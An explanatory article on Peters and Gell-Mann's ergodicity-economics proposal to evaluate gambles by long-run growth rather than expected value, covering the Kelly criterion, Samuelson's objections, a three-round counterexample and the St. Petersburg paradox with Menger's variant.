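# Peters and Gell-Mann on evaluating gambles by growth over time

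## How do Peters and Gell-Mann evaluate a gamble?

In decision theory, a gamble is a set of possible changes in a person's wealth, each with a probability. Lottery tickets, insurance contracts and investments are all gambles in this sense. The oldest rule for choosing between gambles is to take the one with the highest expected value, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) proposed instead choosing the gamble that would make one person's wealth grow fastest in the long run if it were repeated.

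Ole Peters is a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory. Murray Gell-Mann, who died in 2019, won the 1969 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on elementary particles. The journal *Chaos* published their paper in February 2016. A research programme called ergodicity economics has developed around the idea. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Peters began applying statistical physics to economic decisions around 2006, and in June 2025 he and Alexander Adamou published the programme's first textbook.

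The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens gave an early illustration of expected value in 1657. Someone hides 3 shillings in one hand and 7 in the other and lets a guest choose. Huygens held that the offer is worth 5 shillings. Many people refuse gambles that look good by this standard. Expected utility theory accommodates them by having a rational agent maximise the expected value of utility, a number that measures how much the agent prefers each outcome, rather than of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells an example from the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli: a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper cannot. The expected gain is 1,000 ducats for either man, but the pauper is right to refuse if each further ducat adds less utility than the last.

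Peters and Gell-Mann objected to the averaging itself, which both theories use. An expected value is the average payoff across a large group of people who all take the same gamble at once, so physicists also call it the ensemble average. A single person gets one outcome and has to continue from there, without any share of the better outcomes he missed. Gell-Mann told the Santa Fe Institute (2016) that mainstream economics considers "all parallel worlds", whereas he and Peters looked at "what happens in our world across time".

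Peters and Gell-Mann allowed that an expected value can matter to someone for two reasons. The person may belong to a large group that pools its winnings, but they set this case aside because decision theory concerns individuals. Or the expected value may happen to equal what the person will experience over a long time, and most of the paper's mathematics is about when this is true.

### The ergodic property

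In the 1870s, Ludwig Boltzmann asked in his work on thermodynamics when an average over many copies of a system equals the average of one system over time. Peters and Gell-Mann needed only one property from the large theory that grew out of this question. They call a quantity an ergodic observable if its expected value stays constant and its average along a single history converges to that constant, with probability one, as the history grows longer. Exceptions are possible, such as an endless run of heads, but their combined probability is zero.

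The score from throwing a die, for example, is ergodic because its expected value is 3.5 on every throw and one player's average score over many throws also settles at 3.5. The player's running total is not ergodic, since its expected value grows from 3.5 after one throw to 35 after ten. Wealth is like the running total, so Peters and Gell-Mann looked for a quantity that can be computed from wealth and that behaves like the single throws. The quantity they found depends on how each round of the gamble affects the next.

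### When gains add up

Under additive dynamics each round adds a random amount ΔW that does not depend on current wealth. After T rounds,

W(T) = W(0) + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_T

Writing E for the expected value, expected wealth is W(0) + T × E[ΔW]. It shifts with every round unless E[ΔW] is zero, and the spread of possible wealth widens without limit in any case, so wealth is not ergodic. The individual changes are, because they are independent and have the same distribution in every round. Subtract the starting wealth, divide by the number of rounds, and the law of large numbers gives

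[W(T) − W(0)] / T → E[ΔW], with probability one.

The left side is one person's average gain per round over a long history, and the right side is the expected gain from a single round. Maximising the expected gain therefore also maximises the long-run average, and Peters and Gell-Mann call this rule Huygens' criterion. If the gambles take different amounts of time, one must also divide by the duration of a round, a step they say earlier writers usually left out.

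### When gains compound

Under multiplicative dynamics each round multiplies current wealth by a random factor r. The factors come from the original gamble: r = (W(0) + ΔW) / W(0), so that a possible gain of $50 for someone with $100 becomes a factor of 1.5, and remains 1.5 in later rounds however rich or poor the person has become. Now

W(T) = W(0) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

and expected wealth is W(0) × E[r]^T. Wealth is again not ergodic. Neither, this time, are the changes in wealth, whose size depends on how much there is to multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

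ln W(T) = ln W(0) + ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_T

This has the same form as the additive case, with ln W in place of W, and the same argument goes through:

[ln W(T) − ln W(0)] / T → E[ln r], with probability one.

The left side is the time-average growth rate of compounding wealth. The rule is therefore to maximise the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. Peters and Gell-Mann call it Laplace's criterion, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote the formula down in 1814 without remarking on its meaning over time. (John Kelly, at Bell Labs, reached the same rule through information theory in 1956.)

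An expected utility maximiser with a logarithmic utility function would make the same choices. Bernoulli suggested such a function in 1738 because he thought the satisfaction from an extra ducat shrinks in proportion to what one already owns. In the derivation above, the logarithm appears because gains compound and it converts multiplication into addition, not because of any assumption about satisfaction. Peters and Gell-Mann expected the same mathematics to apply to growing populations in biology, where attitudes to money play no part. A person who moves from a compounding gamble to an additive one should keep the logarithm if it describes their taste, but switch to a linear function if it reflects compounding.

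Peters and Gell-Mann's approach differs more sharply from Bernoulli's than from that of present-day decision theorists, who mostly treat utility as a record of preferences and don't need an account of satisfaction. They objected to that modern view for a different reason, arguing that it is circular because the theorist encodes a person's choices in a utility function, applies the formalism, and gets the same choices back.

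They also argued that compounding is usually the better model of real wealth. Additive dynamics give a millionaire and a penniless person the same chance of gaining $10,000, while multiplicative dynamics give them the same chance of gaining 1%. For small stakes the choice hardly matters, as an expansion of the logarithm makes clear:

E[ln(1 + ΔW/W)] ≈ E[ΔW]/W − E[ΔW²]/(2W²)

The first term is Huygens' criterion, scaled by wealth. The second is a penalty for fluctuations, which quickly becomes smaller as the stakes shrink relative to wealth. Huygens was thinking about dice games played for small sums, where his rule works well.

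### The coin toss

The paper's example starts with $1 and a fair coin. Heads raises wealth by 50%, to $1.50, and tails lowers it by 40%, to $0.60. The expected gain from one toss is 5 cents.

Suppose first that the rounds add up, so that every head brings 50 cents and every tail costs 40. The player gains 5 cents a round on average, over time as well as in expectation. After 100 rounds mean and median wealth are both $6, and about 86% of histories end ahead of where they began. (Some pass through negative wealth on the way, so the player needs credit.)

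If the rounds compound, the expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But the expected value of the ergodic observable is negative, ½(ln 1.5 + ln 0.6) ≈ −0.053, which corresponds to a loss of about 5% a round. One head and one tail, in either order, turn $1 into 90 cents. Starting from $1, mean wealth after 100 rounds is about $131 and median wealth is about half a cent. The player has about a 14% chance of getting the 56 or more heads needed to be ahead.

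Peters and Gell-Mann plotted both versions using the same sequence of tosses, which helps show that luck has little to do with the difference. In nearly three quarters of all sequences, the number of heads is between 45 and 55, and the player ends up ahead if the rounds add up and behind if they compound.

The mean of $131 comes mostly from histories with around 71 heads, and a fair coin produces 71 or more only about once in 62,000 attempts. Jason Collins, on his blog, simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100 and tossed 100 times. The median player finished with 52 cents. The average was $16,697, above the expected value of about $13,150, because one player threw 71 heads and finished with $117 million. Without that player, the average would have been about $5,000. When Collins extended the simulation to 1,000 tosses, the average fell to $24, although the expected value was above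 10²³ dollars. For a group's average wealth to come close to the expected value, the group has to be large enough to include these rare winners, and Peters and Gell-Mann note that the necessary size grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Rationality, and what a gamble leaves out

Peters and Gell-Mann therefore proposed a new definition of rationality, under which a rational individual maximises the time-average growth of wealth. To do this, the individual finds the quantity whose changes are ergodic under the given dynamics and maximises its expected change. They did not consider it rational for an individual to maximise the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity. They offered the definition as a null model, a baseline against which to compare behaviour, and they assumed, rather than derived, that people should want long-run growth. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*,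 made this assumption explicit by adding an "ergodicity axiom" to consistency and independence requirements like those behind expected utility theory.

Under the new definition, explaining caution requires no special psychology. Suppose the paper's first toss is a fixed money gamble, 50 cents up or 40 cents down, and its effect on wealth compounds. For someone with $1, the growth rate is negative. For someone with $2, the factors are 1.25 and 0.8, which multiply to 1, so the growth rate is zero. For anyone richer, it is positive. A poorer person who declines the gamble and a richer person who accepts it may therefore have the same aim and temperament.

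A list of outcomes and probabilities is therefore not enough to evaluate a gamble. In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters reports that lecture audiences offered the gamble often ask whether they may repeat it, which in his view is the right question. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, distinguishes two cases. A player with enough money to stake the same sum on a great many tosses at once can count on a return of about 5%, because the separate results add up. A player who lets one stake ride through the same number of tosses in sequence will probably lose nearly all of it. Abramowitz calls the answer indeterminate for a single toss when nothing is said about what comes before or after. Even the two sides of one bet can face different dynamics. If a roulette player always stakes a fixed fraction of his money, his results compound but the casino's do not.

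Peters and Gell-Mann went further and called the one-shot gamble, the standard object of decision theory, ill-conceived. Someone who loses his house on a bet cannot bet the house again, so every gamble affects which gambles remain possible. They allowed one exception, a coin toss after which the player, who does not believe in an afterlife, dies. Decision theorists dispute how much their view leaves out, but it at least makes clear that whoever models a choice must specify how the gamble's results accumulate, since circumstances determine this even when the person chooses the gamble.

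### Other kinds of wealth process

Pure addition and pure compounding are two special cases. When the paper came out, AIP Publishing, which publishes *Chaos*, described the general treatment as something for Peters and Gell-Mann to do later. Peters and Adamou worked it out, for wealth that moves continuously. Let wealth x follow

dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dB

where dB is a small random shock, b(x) sets the size of the random swings at each level of wealth, and a(x) is the drift, the average movement per unit of time. The aim is to find an ergodicity transformation f(x), a function of wealth whose changes have the same distribution at all times:

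df = α dt + β dB, with α and β constant.

Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes, links the two equations:

α = a(x) f′(x) + ½ b(x)² f″(x)

β = b(x) f′(x)

By the second line f′(x) = β/b(x), so the swings alone fix the shape of the transformation: it is steep where they are small and flat where they are large. Putting this into the first line gives the condition that the drift has to meet:

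a(x) = (α/β) b(x) + ½ b(x) b′(x)

If a process meets the condition, integrating β/b(x) gives its transformation. A person who uses that function as a utility function maximises long-run growth. One can also start with a utility function and find the wealth process for which using it would maximise long-run growth.

| Transformation f(x) | Size of swings b(x) | Drift a(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x | β | α |
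| √x | 2β√x | 2α√x + β² |
| ln x | βx | (α + ½β²)x |
| eˣ | βe⁻ˣ | αe⁻ˣ − ½β²e⁻²ˣ |

The Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed the square root as a utility function in 1728, ten years before Bernoulli published the logarithm. The square root corresponds to a process partway between adding and compounding. When wealth quadruples, its swings double in size, whereas they would stay the same under additive dynamics and quadruple under multiplicative dynamics. This correspondence holds only while wealth stays above zero, because negative numbers have no real square root.

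Lawson works through the wider family of cases in which fluctuations grow as x^γ, where x is wealth. The transformation is then x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm when γ = 1. Economists interpret γ in this function as a person's degree of risk aversion. Here γ measures how steeply fluctuations rise with wealth, which is a fact about the person's circumstances. The last row of the table gives an exponential. An economist would call someone with that utility function risk-seeking, but if fluctuations shrink as wealth rises, that person's wealth grows faster than a cautious person's.

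Many processes fail the condition, including some ordinary ones. Wealth that drifts back towards a fixed level, with swings of constant size, has no ergodicity transformation, because constant swings require constant drift. The wealth of a household that saves part of a fixed salary and holds the savings in shares has none either. The shares make the swings proportional to wealth, so the drift would have to be proportional to wealth too, but the salary adds a constant. If the returns are good enough, the household's wealth still approaches a steady exponential growth rate as the salary becomes insignificant beside it. There is even a function of wealth whose expected change per unit of time always equals that rate, but it is not an ergodicity transformation. Its swings are smaller at low wealth than at high wealth, whereas the changes in an ergodicity transformation must have the same distribution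 at all times.

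## How does the proposal relate to the Kelly criterion, and is fastest growth the right goal?

Gamblers and investors have used the half of Peters and Gell-Mann's rule that covers compounding since the 1950s, when it became known as the Kelly criterion. Under this criterion, a person who can repeat a bet and reinvest the winnings stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth after the bet.

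Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, was looking for a practical meaning for Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a noisy channel carries. He imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds. The wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected wealth, but the first wrong message ruins him. If he stakes a fixed fraction s instead, each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + s and each loss by 1 − s, and with probability one his growth rate per bet settles at

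G = q log(1 + s) + p log(1 − s)

This is largest when s = q − p. With a wire that is right 60% of the time, he should stake 20% of his wealth, which then grows by about 2% a bet. If the logarithms are to base 2, the maximum of G equals Shannon's transmission rate.

Kelly also anticipated much of Peters and Gell-Mann's reasoning. He wrote that the gambler's use of the logarithm had "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". Kelly used it for the same reason they did, because it turns compounding into addition. He also described an additive case, in which a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week, without reinvesting his winnings, should maximise expected value. Kelly's 1956 paper therefore already contained both of Peters and Gell-Mann's criteria and the reason for switching between them.

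### Choosing the stake in the coin toss

Peters and Gell-Mann's coin adds 50% to the money staked or takes away 40%. A player who stakes a fraction s of his wealth and keeps the rest has a time-average growth rate of

½ ln(1 + 0.5s) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.5(1 − 0.4s) = 0.4(1 + 0.5s), so the best stake is a quarter.

| Share of wealth staked | Factor for heads | Factor for tails | Growth of expected wealth per round | Time-average growth per round |
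|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 1.0625 | 0.95 | 0.625% | 0.47% |
| One quarter | 1.125 | 0.90 | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| One half | 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.5% | 0 |
| Everything | 1.5 | 0.60 | 5% | −5.1% |

The more a player stakes, the faster his expected wealth grows. But the growth he experiences over time is highest when he stakes a quarter of his wealth and negative when he stakes more than half. A bet that shrinks his wealth when he stakes everything can therefore still be worth taking at a smaller stake.

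### The forerunners and what Peters adds

The idea is older than Kelly. The earliest example in *Ergodicity economics*, Peters's history of the field, comes from the mathematician William Allen Whitworth in 1870. Whitworth considered a fair coin toss that raises or lowers the player's current wager by 10%. One head and one tail leave 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the money, a loss of about 0.5% a round. Henry Latané brought the criterion into finance in 1959, according to *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026). The mathematician Edward Thorp used it to size his bets at blackjack and later to manage money on Wall Street.

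Peters acknowledges that the proposal builds on earlier work. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (2023), a hostile article, quotes him as writing, "Our modest contribution is to frame these observations as a question of ergodicity". In his history, he claims some original discoveries but takes particular pleasure in having contributed to a "synthesis" of work by people who mostly did not know of one another. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) criticise ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification".

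For compounding wealth, the two rules give identical advice. Peters and Gell-Mann go further than Kelly by extending the rule to other wealth processes, although Peters notes that Peter Carr and Umberto Cherubini found this extension independently. The more contentious difference is that Peters and Gell-Mann define rational choice as maximising growth, and so they inherited a dispute that economists had been having with Kelly's followers since the 1960s. Kelly only assumed that his gambler would maximise growth, and he allowed that if play stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune against being broke.

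### What the long-run theorem says

Suppose two people bet on the same sequence of compounding gambles, and the first has the higher time-average growth rate, g₁ > g₂. If both start with the same wealth, then

[ln W₁(T) − ln W₂(T)] / T → g₁ − g₂, with probability one.

The probability that the first person is ahead after T rounds therefore approaches one as T grows. In fact, with probability one, the first person is always ahead after some point. Kelly showed this stronger result for his gambler against anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time* (2019) recounts that in 1961 Leo Breiman extended the comparison to any essentially different strategy and showed that the Kelly bettor also reaches a distant wealth goal in the shortest average time.

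How soon the faster-growing strategy pulls ahead depends on which strategies are compared. In the coin toss, a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth is ahead of one who stakes everything in about 62% of histories after ten tosses and 96% after a hundred. After a thousand, there are fewer than one in ten million exceptions. But against a player who stakes an eighth, the player who stakes a quarter is ahead only 62% of the time after a hundred tosses. It takes about 3,500 tosses to reach 95%, or nearly ten years at one toss a day.

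The theorem also doesn't limit how badly the faster-growing strategy can do in the meantime. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a simulation in which a bettor with $1,000 makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 runs, the median final sum with Kelly betting was $17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than a hundred times the starting sum. But 130 runs ended without a profit, and the worst finished with $18. Staking half as much lowered the median to $8,043, but only 46 runs ended without a profit. Ziemba favours Kelly betting and has used it himself, but he accepts that betting half the Kelly stake is much safer.

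### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson reportedly called Kelly's work "a complete swindle", but his published objection was more careful. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he agreed that maximising growth makes it "virtually certain" that a person will end a long sequence richer than under another strategy. He denied that this makes it the best strategy by the standard of expected utility, however many rounds are played. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he conceded that someone who maximises the logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat him over enough rounds, but said he acts to meet his "own tastes for risk".

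The coin toss illustrates the point for someone who cares only about expected wealth. Staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.05 a round, and staking a quarter multiplies it by 1.0125. After 100 rounds from $1, the expected values are about $131 and $3.46. The player who stakes a quarter is ahead in 96% of histories, but in some of the others the player who stakes everything is so far ahead that his average wealth is higher. Over more rounds those histories become rarer, but the sums in them grow more than enough to compensate.

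Cautious people can disagree with Kelly as well. Samuelson used utility functions of the form W^γ/γ, where γ is any number except zero. If the rounds are independent and r is the factor by which one round multiplies wealth, expected utility after T rounds is

W(0)^γ × (E[r^γ])^T / γ

The best fixed stake maximises E[r^γ]/γ, which does not depend on T. With γ = −1, the best stake in the coin toss is about 12.5%, roughly half of Kelly's 25%, whether the player faces one toss or a million. Some defenders of the growth rule had tried to derive it by letting the horizon go to infinity. Robert Merton and Samuelson criticised this approach in a 1974 article, which had circulated in 1972 as *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*. As Ziemba summarises the criticism, the limit of expected utility is not itself an expected utility, so a rule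 derived this way need not be consistent with expected utility theory.

Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain why the law of large numbers fails to persuade such people. They show that over a long horizon, a person with one of these utility functions in effect chooses like a Kelly bettor who expects a particular frequency of good and bad rounds, different from the typical one. In the coin toss, the player who maximises expected wealth acts as if 71% of tosses will be heads, and with such a coin, staking everything would give the fastest growth available without borrowing. The player with γ = −1 acts as if 47% will be heads. Oddly, such a person would not give up even a small fraction of her long-run growth rate to learn the true frequency in advance. Eden and colleagues do not say whether people ought to choose like this, but they note that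 some philosophers call it fanatical to let negligible chances of enormous rewards drive a choice.

That is roughly what Kelly's defenders object to. According to *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives*, the counterexamples depend on events whose probability vanishes over time, and anyone who follows them will almost surely end up with less utility by his own measure. Peters and Adamou write more bluntly that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Over a long enough run this is true in nearly every history, but it doesn't show that Samuelson contradicted himself, because he never proposed to maximise the utility he would most probably get. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether an enormous gain in a very unlikely history should count in proportion to its probability. If a person's preferences give it that weight, the growth theorem is no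 reason to change them. As *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) observes, Samuelson was mostly resisting the claim that Kelly betting suits every investor, and Ziemba, though enthusiastic about Kelly betting, agrees that it doesn't.

### An example with three rounds

Samuelson's counterexamples involve people with particular tastes. The economists Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, looked for a case where almost everyone would reject the growth rule. In their example, a person has $10,000 and must choose between two processes that run for three rounds.

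Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round. The $10,000 becomes $10, then one cent, then a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999. With probability 0.0001, it instead multiplies wealth by 10^(−200,000), which leaves practically nothing. The person has a 99.97% chance of three good rounds, which would turn the $10,000 into $10 million.

Measured in powers of ten, the time-average growth rates per round are

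A: −3

B: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−200,000) ≈ −19

A has the higher growth rate, so the rule picks certain ruin. Expected logarithmic utility also ranks A above B. The expected logarithm (to base 10) of final wealth is −5 under A and about −53 under B, so the example is as awkward for Bernoulli's utility function as for Peters. An expected utility theorist can respond by choosing another function. With Cramer's square root, for example, the expected utility of B is about 3,161 and that of A is about 0.003. Peters and Gell-Mann cannot do this, because in their theory the compounding requires the logarithm.

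Three rounds are far too few for the long-run argument to apply. A growth rate describes what a person will experience only when the history is long enough to include rare events in roughly their expected proportion, and B's disaster happens about once in 10,000 rounds. A becomes more likely than not to be ahead only after about 6,900 rounds. By then A has divided the original $10,000 by 1,000 about 6,900 times, so even if A is ahead, both amounts are too small to pay out in any currency.

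The example also depends on requiring the person to stake all his wealth in every round. Kelly listed the ability to vary the stake among the essential requirements of his theory. If the person started with one dollar and could keep one ten-thousandth of his wealth out of process B in each round, B would have a growth rate of almost tenfold a round and would rank first under the rule by a wide margin. This point defends Kelly's advice to bettors better than it defends Peters and Gell-Mann's criterion, which they also meant to rank gambles with a fixed stake.

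Pointing out that three rounds is a short time doesn't fully answer the objection either. Doctor and colleagues note that making the disaster rarer and more severe produces a similar example for any finite number of rounds. No horizon is long enough to make the growth rate a safe guide to every gamble. To avoid the objection, Peters and Gell-Mann would have to restrict the rule to gambles whose important outcomes are likely to occur within the time the person has. They had already set aside the coin toss a player makes just before dying, and three rounds followed by a final payout are closer to that case than to a lifetime of investing.

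### Preferring more wealth to less

Peters answered the three economists in *Nature Physics*, in *Reply to: Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). A more formal defence of growth as a goal came later, from Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. They start from a person who wants more wealth rather than less and has no particular attitude to risk. With certain outcomes, this preference is enough to make a choice. With uncertain ones it usually isn't, because either option might turn out better. Peters and Adamou's answer is to wait. The person should choose the process x over an alternative x* if, for any small number ε, there is a length of time Δt after which

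P(Δx > Δx*) > 1 − ε

where Δx and Δx* are the changes in wealth over that time. In other words, the chosen process will leave the person richer with any degree of certainty he likes, provided he waits long enough. When the ergodicity transformation exists, this is equivalent to choosing the higher time-average growth rate. Peters and Adamou add an evolutionary argument, that people who choose in this way will accumulate more resources than others and eventually dominate their environment. That is a reason to expect such behaviour to spread, though it would not have moved Samuelson, who already expected to be beaten.

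The defence explains why someone with a long future might care about growth without having logarithmic utility for money, but it depends on playing for many rounds. In the three-round example, the probability that A leaves the person richer than B is 0.03%, so someone who simply prefers more wealth to less, and who will stop after the third round, should take B. Under the growth rule they would take A, even though this same preference is supposed to justify the rule.

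Ford and Kay made a related complaint that ergodicity economics avoids the core problem of decision under uncertainty by operating only where no measurable uncertainty is left. The *Reply* by Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), who include Peters and Adamou, disputed this reading. Peters and Adamou's criterion contains probabilities at every finite time, and the randomness disappears only in the limit. But the criterion includes no rule for how close to certainty is close enough, or for what to do when the available time falls short. A player with a hundred tosses left, choosing between staking a quarter and staking an eighth, knows that the quarter has a 62% chance of leaving him richer than the eighth would, but will lose him more money if the tosses go badly. To decide, he has to weigh the size of the possible gains and losses against their probabilities.

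## Does it resolve the St. Petersburg paradox?

The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a lottery with an infinite expected payout. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, which has probability 2^(−n), the ticket holder receives $2^(n−1). A head on the first toss brings $1, on the second $2, on the third $4, and so on. Each possibility adds the same amount to the expected payout:

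½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum grows without limit, so anyone who maximises expected wealth should pay whatever the seller asks. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, many commentators agree with the philosopher Ian Hacking that few people would pay even $25.

The mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, with a die instead of a coin. His letters, translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), cover nearly twenty years of attempts to solve it. Gabriel Cramer, who introduced the coin, suggested that sums above 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) bring no further pleasure, which makes the lottery worth 13 coins. Nicolas thought that people treat very small probabilities as zero. He therefore valued the lottery at 2 or 2½ coins for someone who refuses to pay 20, but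 he could not say how small a probability must be before one may ignore it.

Nicolas Bernoulli's cousin Daniel proposed valuing the gamble using the logarithm of the player's wealth. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), he calculated that a ticket is worth about three ducats to someone who owns ten, four to someone who owns 100 and six to someone who owns 1,000. Nicolas found the theory "most ingenious" but not a solution, because he wanted to know what price would be fair between two players, not how much pleasure the money would give one of them.

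### The break-even price

Peters and Gell-Mann get a finite price by assuming that the rounds compound. For a player with wealth W who pays P for a ticket, the time-average growth rate per round is

g = Σ 2^(−n) × ln[(W − P + 2^(n−1)) / W]

where the sum runs over all n from 1 upwards. It converges because the logarithm of the payout rises only in proportion to n, while the probability halves with each toss. The player should buy if g is positive. With $100, g is zero at a price of about $4.36. A player who pays this much loses money in seven rounds out of eight, and the rare large payouts make up for it.

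The break-even price rises by roughly 50 cents each time wealth doubles. It is about $6 for someone with $1,000 and $11 for a millionaire, and a price of $20 would make sense only for someone with nearly $300 billion. Expected logarithmic utility gives exactly the same prices. Peters had already derived the formula in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), and he advised against treating it as a justification for logarithmic utility.

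### Fixed payouts and payouts that scale with wealth

The derivation works only if the ticket price and payouts in later rounds rise and fall in proportion to the player's wealth. If the player's $100 becomes $200, the next ticket must cost $8.72 and pay $2, $4, $8 and so on. But the traditional lottery pays the same sums regardless of the player's wealth.

Peters recognised this difficulty in 2010. He wrote that the same lottery has a different growth rate after each round because the player's wealth has changed. He answered that over a long enough time people face equivalent decisions again, for example with the same wealth and the same ticket price. The order of multiplication does not affect a product, so he could group these rounds and apply the formula to them. The grouping is valid, but it doesn't show that the player gets richer over time. Someone who keeps returning to $100 does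 not, even if the growth rate in the selected rounds is positive. The problem can be avoided by assuming that the lottery scales with wealth, but that assumption changes the lottery.

Under additive dynamics, where gains and losses from fixed-dollar rounds add up, a player following Peters and Gell-Mann's growth rule maximises the expected change in wealth. This is infinite at any ticket price, so the player should buy at any price, which is the conclusion that made the lottery a paradox. The ergodic property fails because the average payout doesn't settle at a finite value, but typically rises by about 50 cents each time the number of rounds doubles. A player with unlimited credit will therefore eventually come out ahead at any price, although at $10 a ticket it takes well over 100,000 rounds to have even a 50% chance of being ahead.

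Peters and Gell-Mann see this as a reason to reject additive dynamics. But the lottery's terms fix the payouts in dollars, and a player cannot make them scale with wealth by reinvesting.

Suppose a player who can't borrow starts with $100 and buys the same fixed-dollar ticket for $4.36 every round for as long as he can afford it. He has about a 58% chance of eventually running out of money. Otherwise his wealth grows without limit. He would break even at $4.36 if the lottery scaled with his wealth, but that price is a poor guide to what happens when the stakes are fixed.

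Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, objected to the use of time on other grounds. He pointed out that a single random number between 0 and 1 can replace the series of coin tosses, so the lottery need not involve a sequence of events. This is true but does not affect the argument, because Peters had already assumed that all the tosses in a round happen at once. The time in his average is the time over which a person plays many rounds.

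### Menger's faster-growing payouts

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that the logarithm solves only the original version of the paradox. He let the payouts grow much faster:

D(n) = W × exp(2^n) − W

For a player with $100, the first four payouts are about $639, $5,360, $298,000 and $889 million. If the ticket is free, a first head on toss n raises the logarithm of the player's wealth by 2^n. This has probability 2^(−n), so every n adds 1 to the expected gain in the logarithm, which is again infinite. The same method works for any utility function that rises without limit, because one can choose payouts with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper bound.

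Many economists agreed that utility must be bounded. Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism", and *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* also lists Robert Aumann and William Vickrey among those who required bounded utility. The requirement matters to Peters and Gell-Mann because it excludes both functions they use, the linear and the logarithmic.

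### Did Menger forget the ticket price?

Peters and Gell-Mann trace Menger's conclusion to a slip by Daniel Bernoulli. In one passage, Bernoulli advises people to stake no more than the sum whose loss would reduce their utility by as much as they expect to gain. This works for an even bet. Someone with 100 ducats and an even chance of winning another 100 should risk at most 50, and expected logarithmic utility gives the same answer. But the buyer of a lottery ticket pays whether he wins or not, so the price must be subtracted from every outcome. In Peters and Gell-Mann's account, Laplace made this correction in 1814 without mentioning it, and Menger returned to Bernoulli's faulty version and then left out the price.

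Bernoulli had in fact made the correction himself. When he reaches the St. Petersburg lottery, he notes that a buyer should pay a slightly different amount from what the ticket would be worth "were it already in his possession". He then subtracts the price x from every outcome:

(a + 1 − x)^(1/2) × (a + 2 − x)^(1/4) × (a + 4 − x)^(1/8) × … = a

Here a is the buyer's wealth. Taking logarithms turns this equation into the condition that g is zero. Peters, in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738*, accepts that the equation is correct but says that Bernoulli used it only as an approximation to his faulty rule. But Bernoulli gives the equation as the way to determine the price, and says that for a large fortune the value of a ticket already owned is a good approximation to that price.

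For a player with $100, the three ways of valuing a ticket nearly agree on the original lottery but differ enormously on Menger's.

| Value of a ticket to a player with $100 | Original lottery | Menger's lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price under Bernoulli's stake rule | $4.20 | Just under $100 |
| Highest price with the price taken off every outcome | $4.36 | Just under $739 |
| Sure sum as good as a free ticket | $4.39 | No finite sum |

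The middle row supports Peters and Gell-Mann. As the price approaches $739, a head on the first toss leaves the player with almost nothing. The logarithm of his wealth then falls towards minus infinity, and under multiplicative dynamics nobody recovers from zero. A player with logarithmic utility would therefore refuse any price of W + D(1) or more, where D(1) is the smallest payout, however fast the other payouts grow. The economist Kenneth Arrow had summarised Menger as showing that the player would pay any finite amount, which is wrong for logarithmic utility.

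In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) found another weakness. Menger thought it obvious that no normal person would risk his whole fortune on the modified lottery. But a player who pays his entire $100 for a ticket gets back at least $639, so he isn't risking anything.

Varma defended Menger by pointing to the bottom row. He cited a footnote in which Samuelson observes that Bernoulli and Menger were mostly asking what sum would leave a person as well off as a free ticket would. In Menger's lottery, no finite sum is enough. Varma agreed with Peters that this does not make the buying price infinite, but said Menger had never claimed it was.

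Varma's defence is sound, and it applies to the growth rule as well as to utility. A player who follows the rule would choose a free ticket in Menger's lottery over any guaranteed rate of growth. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore refuted a common version of Menger's argument but not his central result, that every unbounded utility function gives some lottery an infinite value. Andreozzi (2021), in *Ergodicity in Economics*, also found Peters's case against bounded utility unconvincing.

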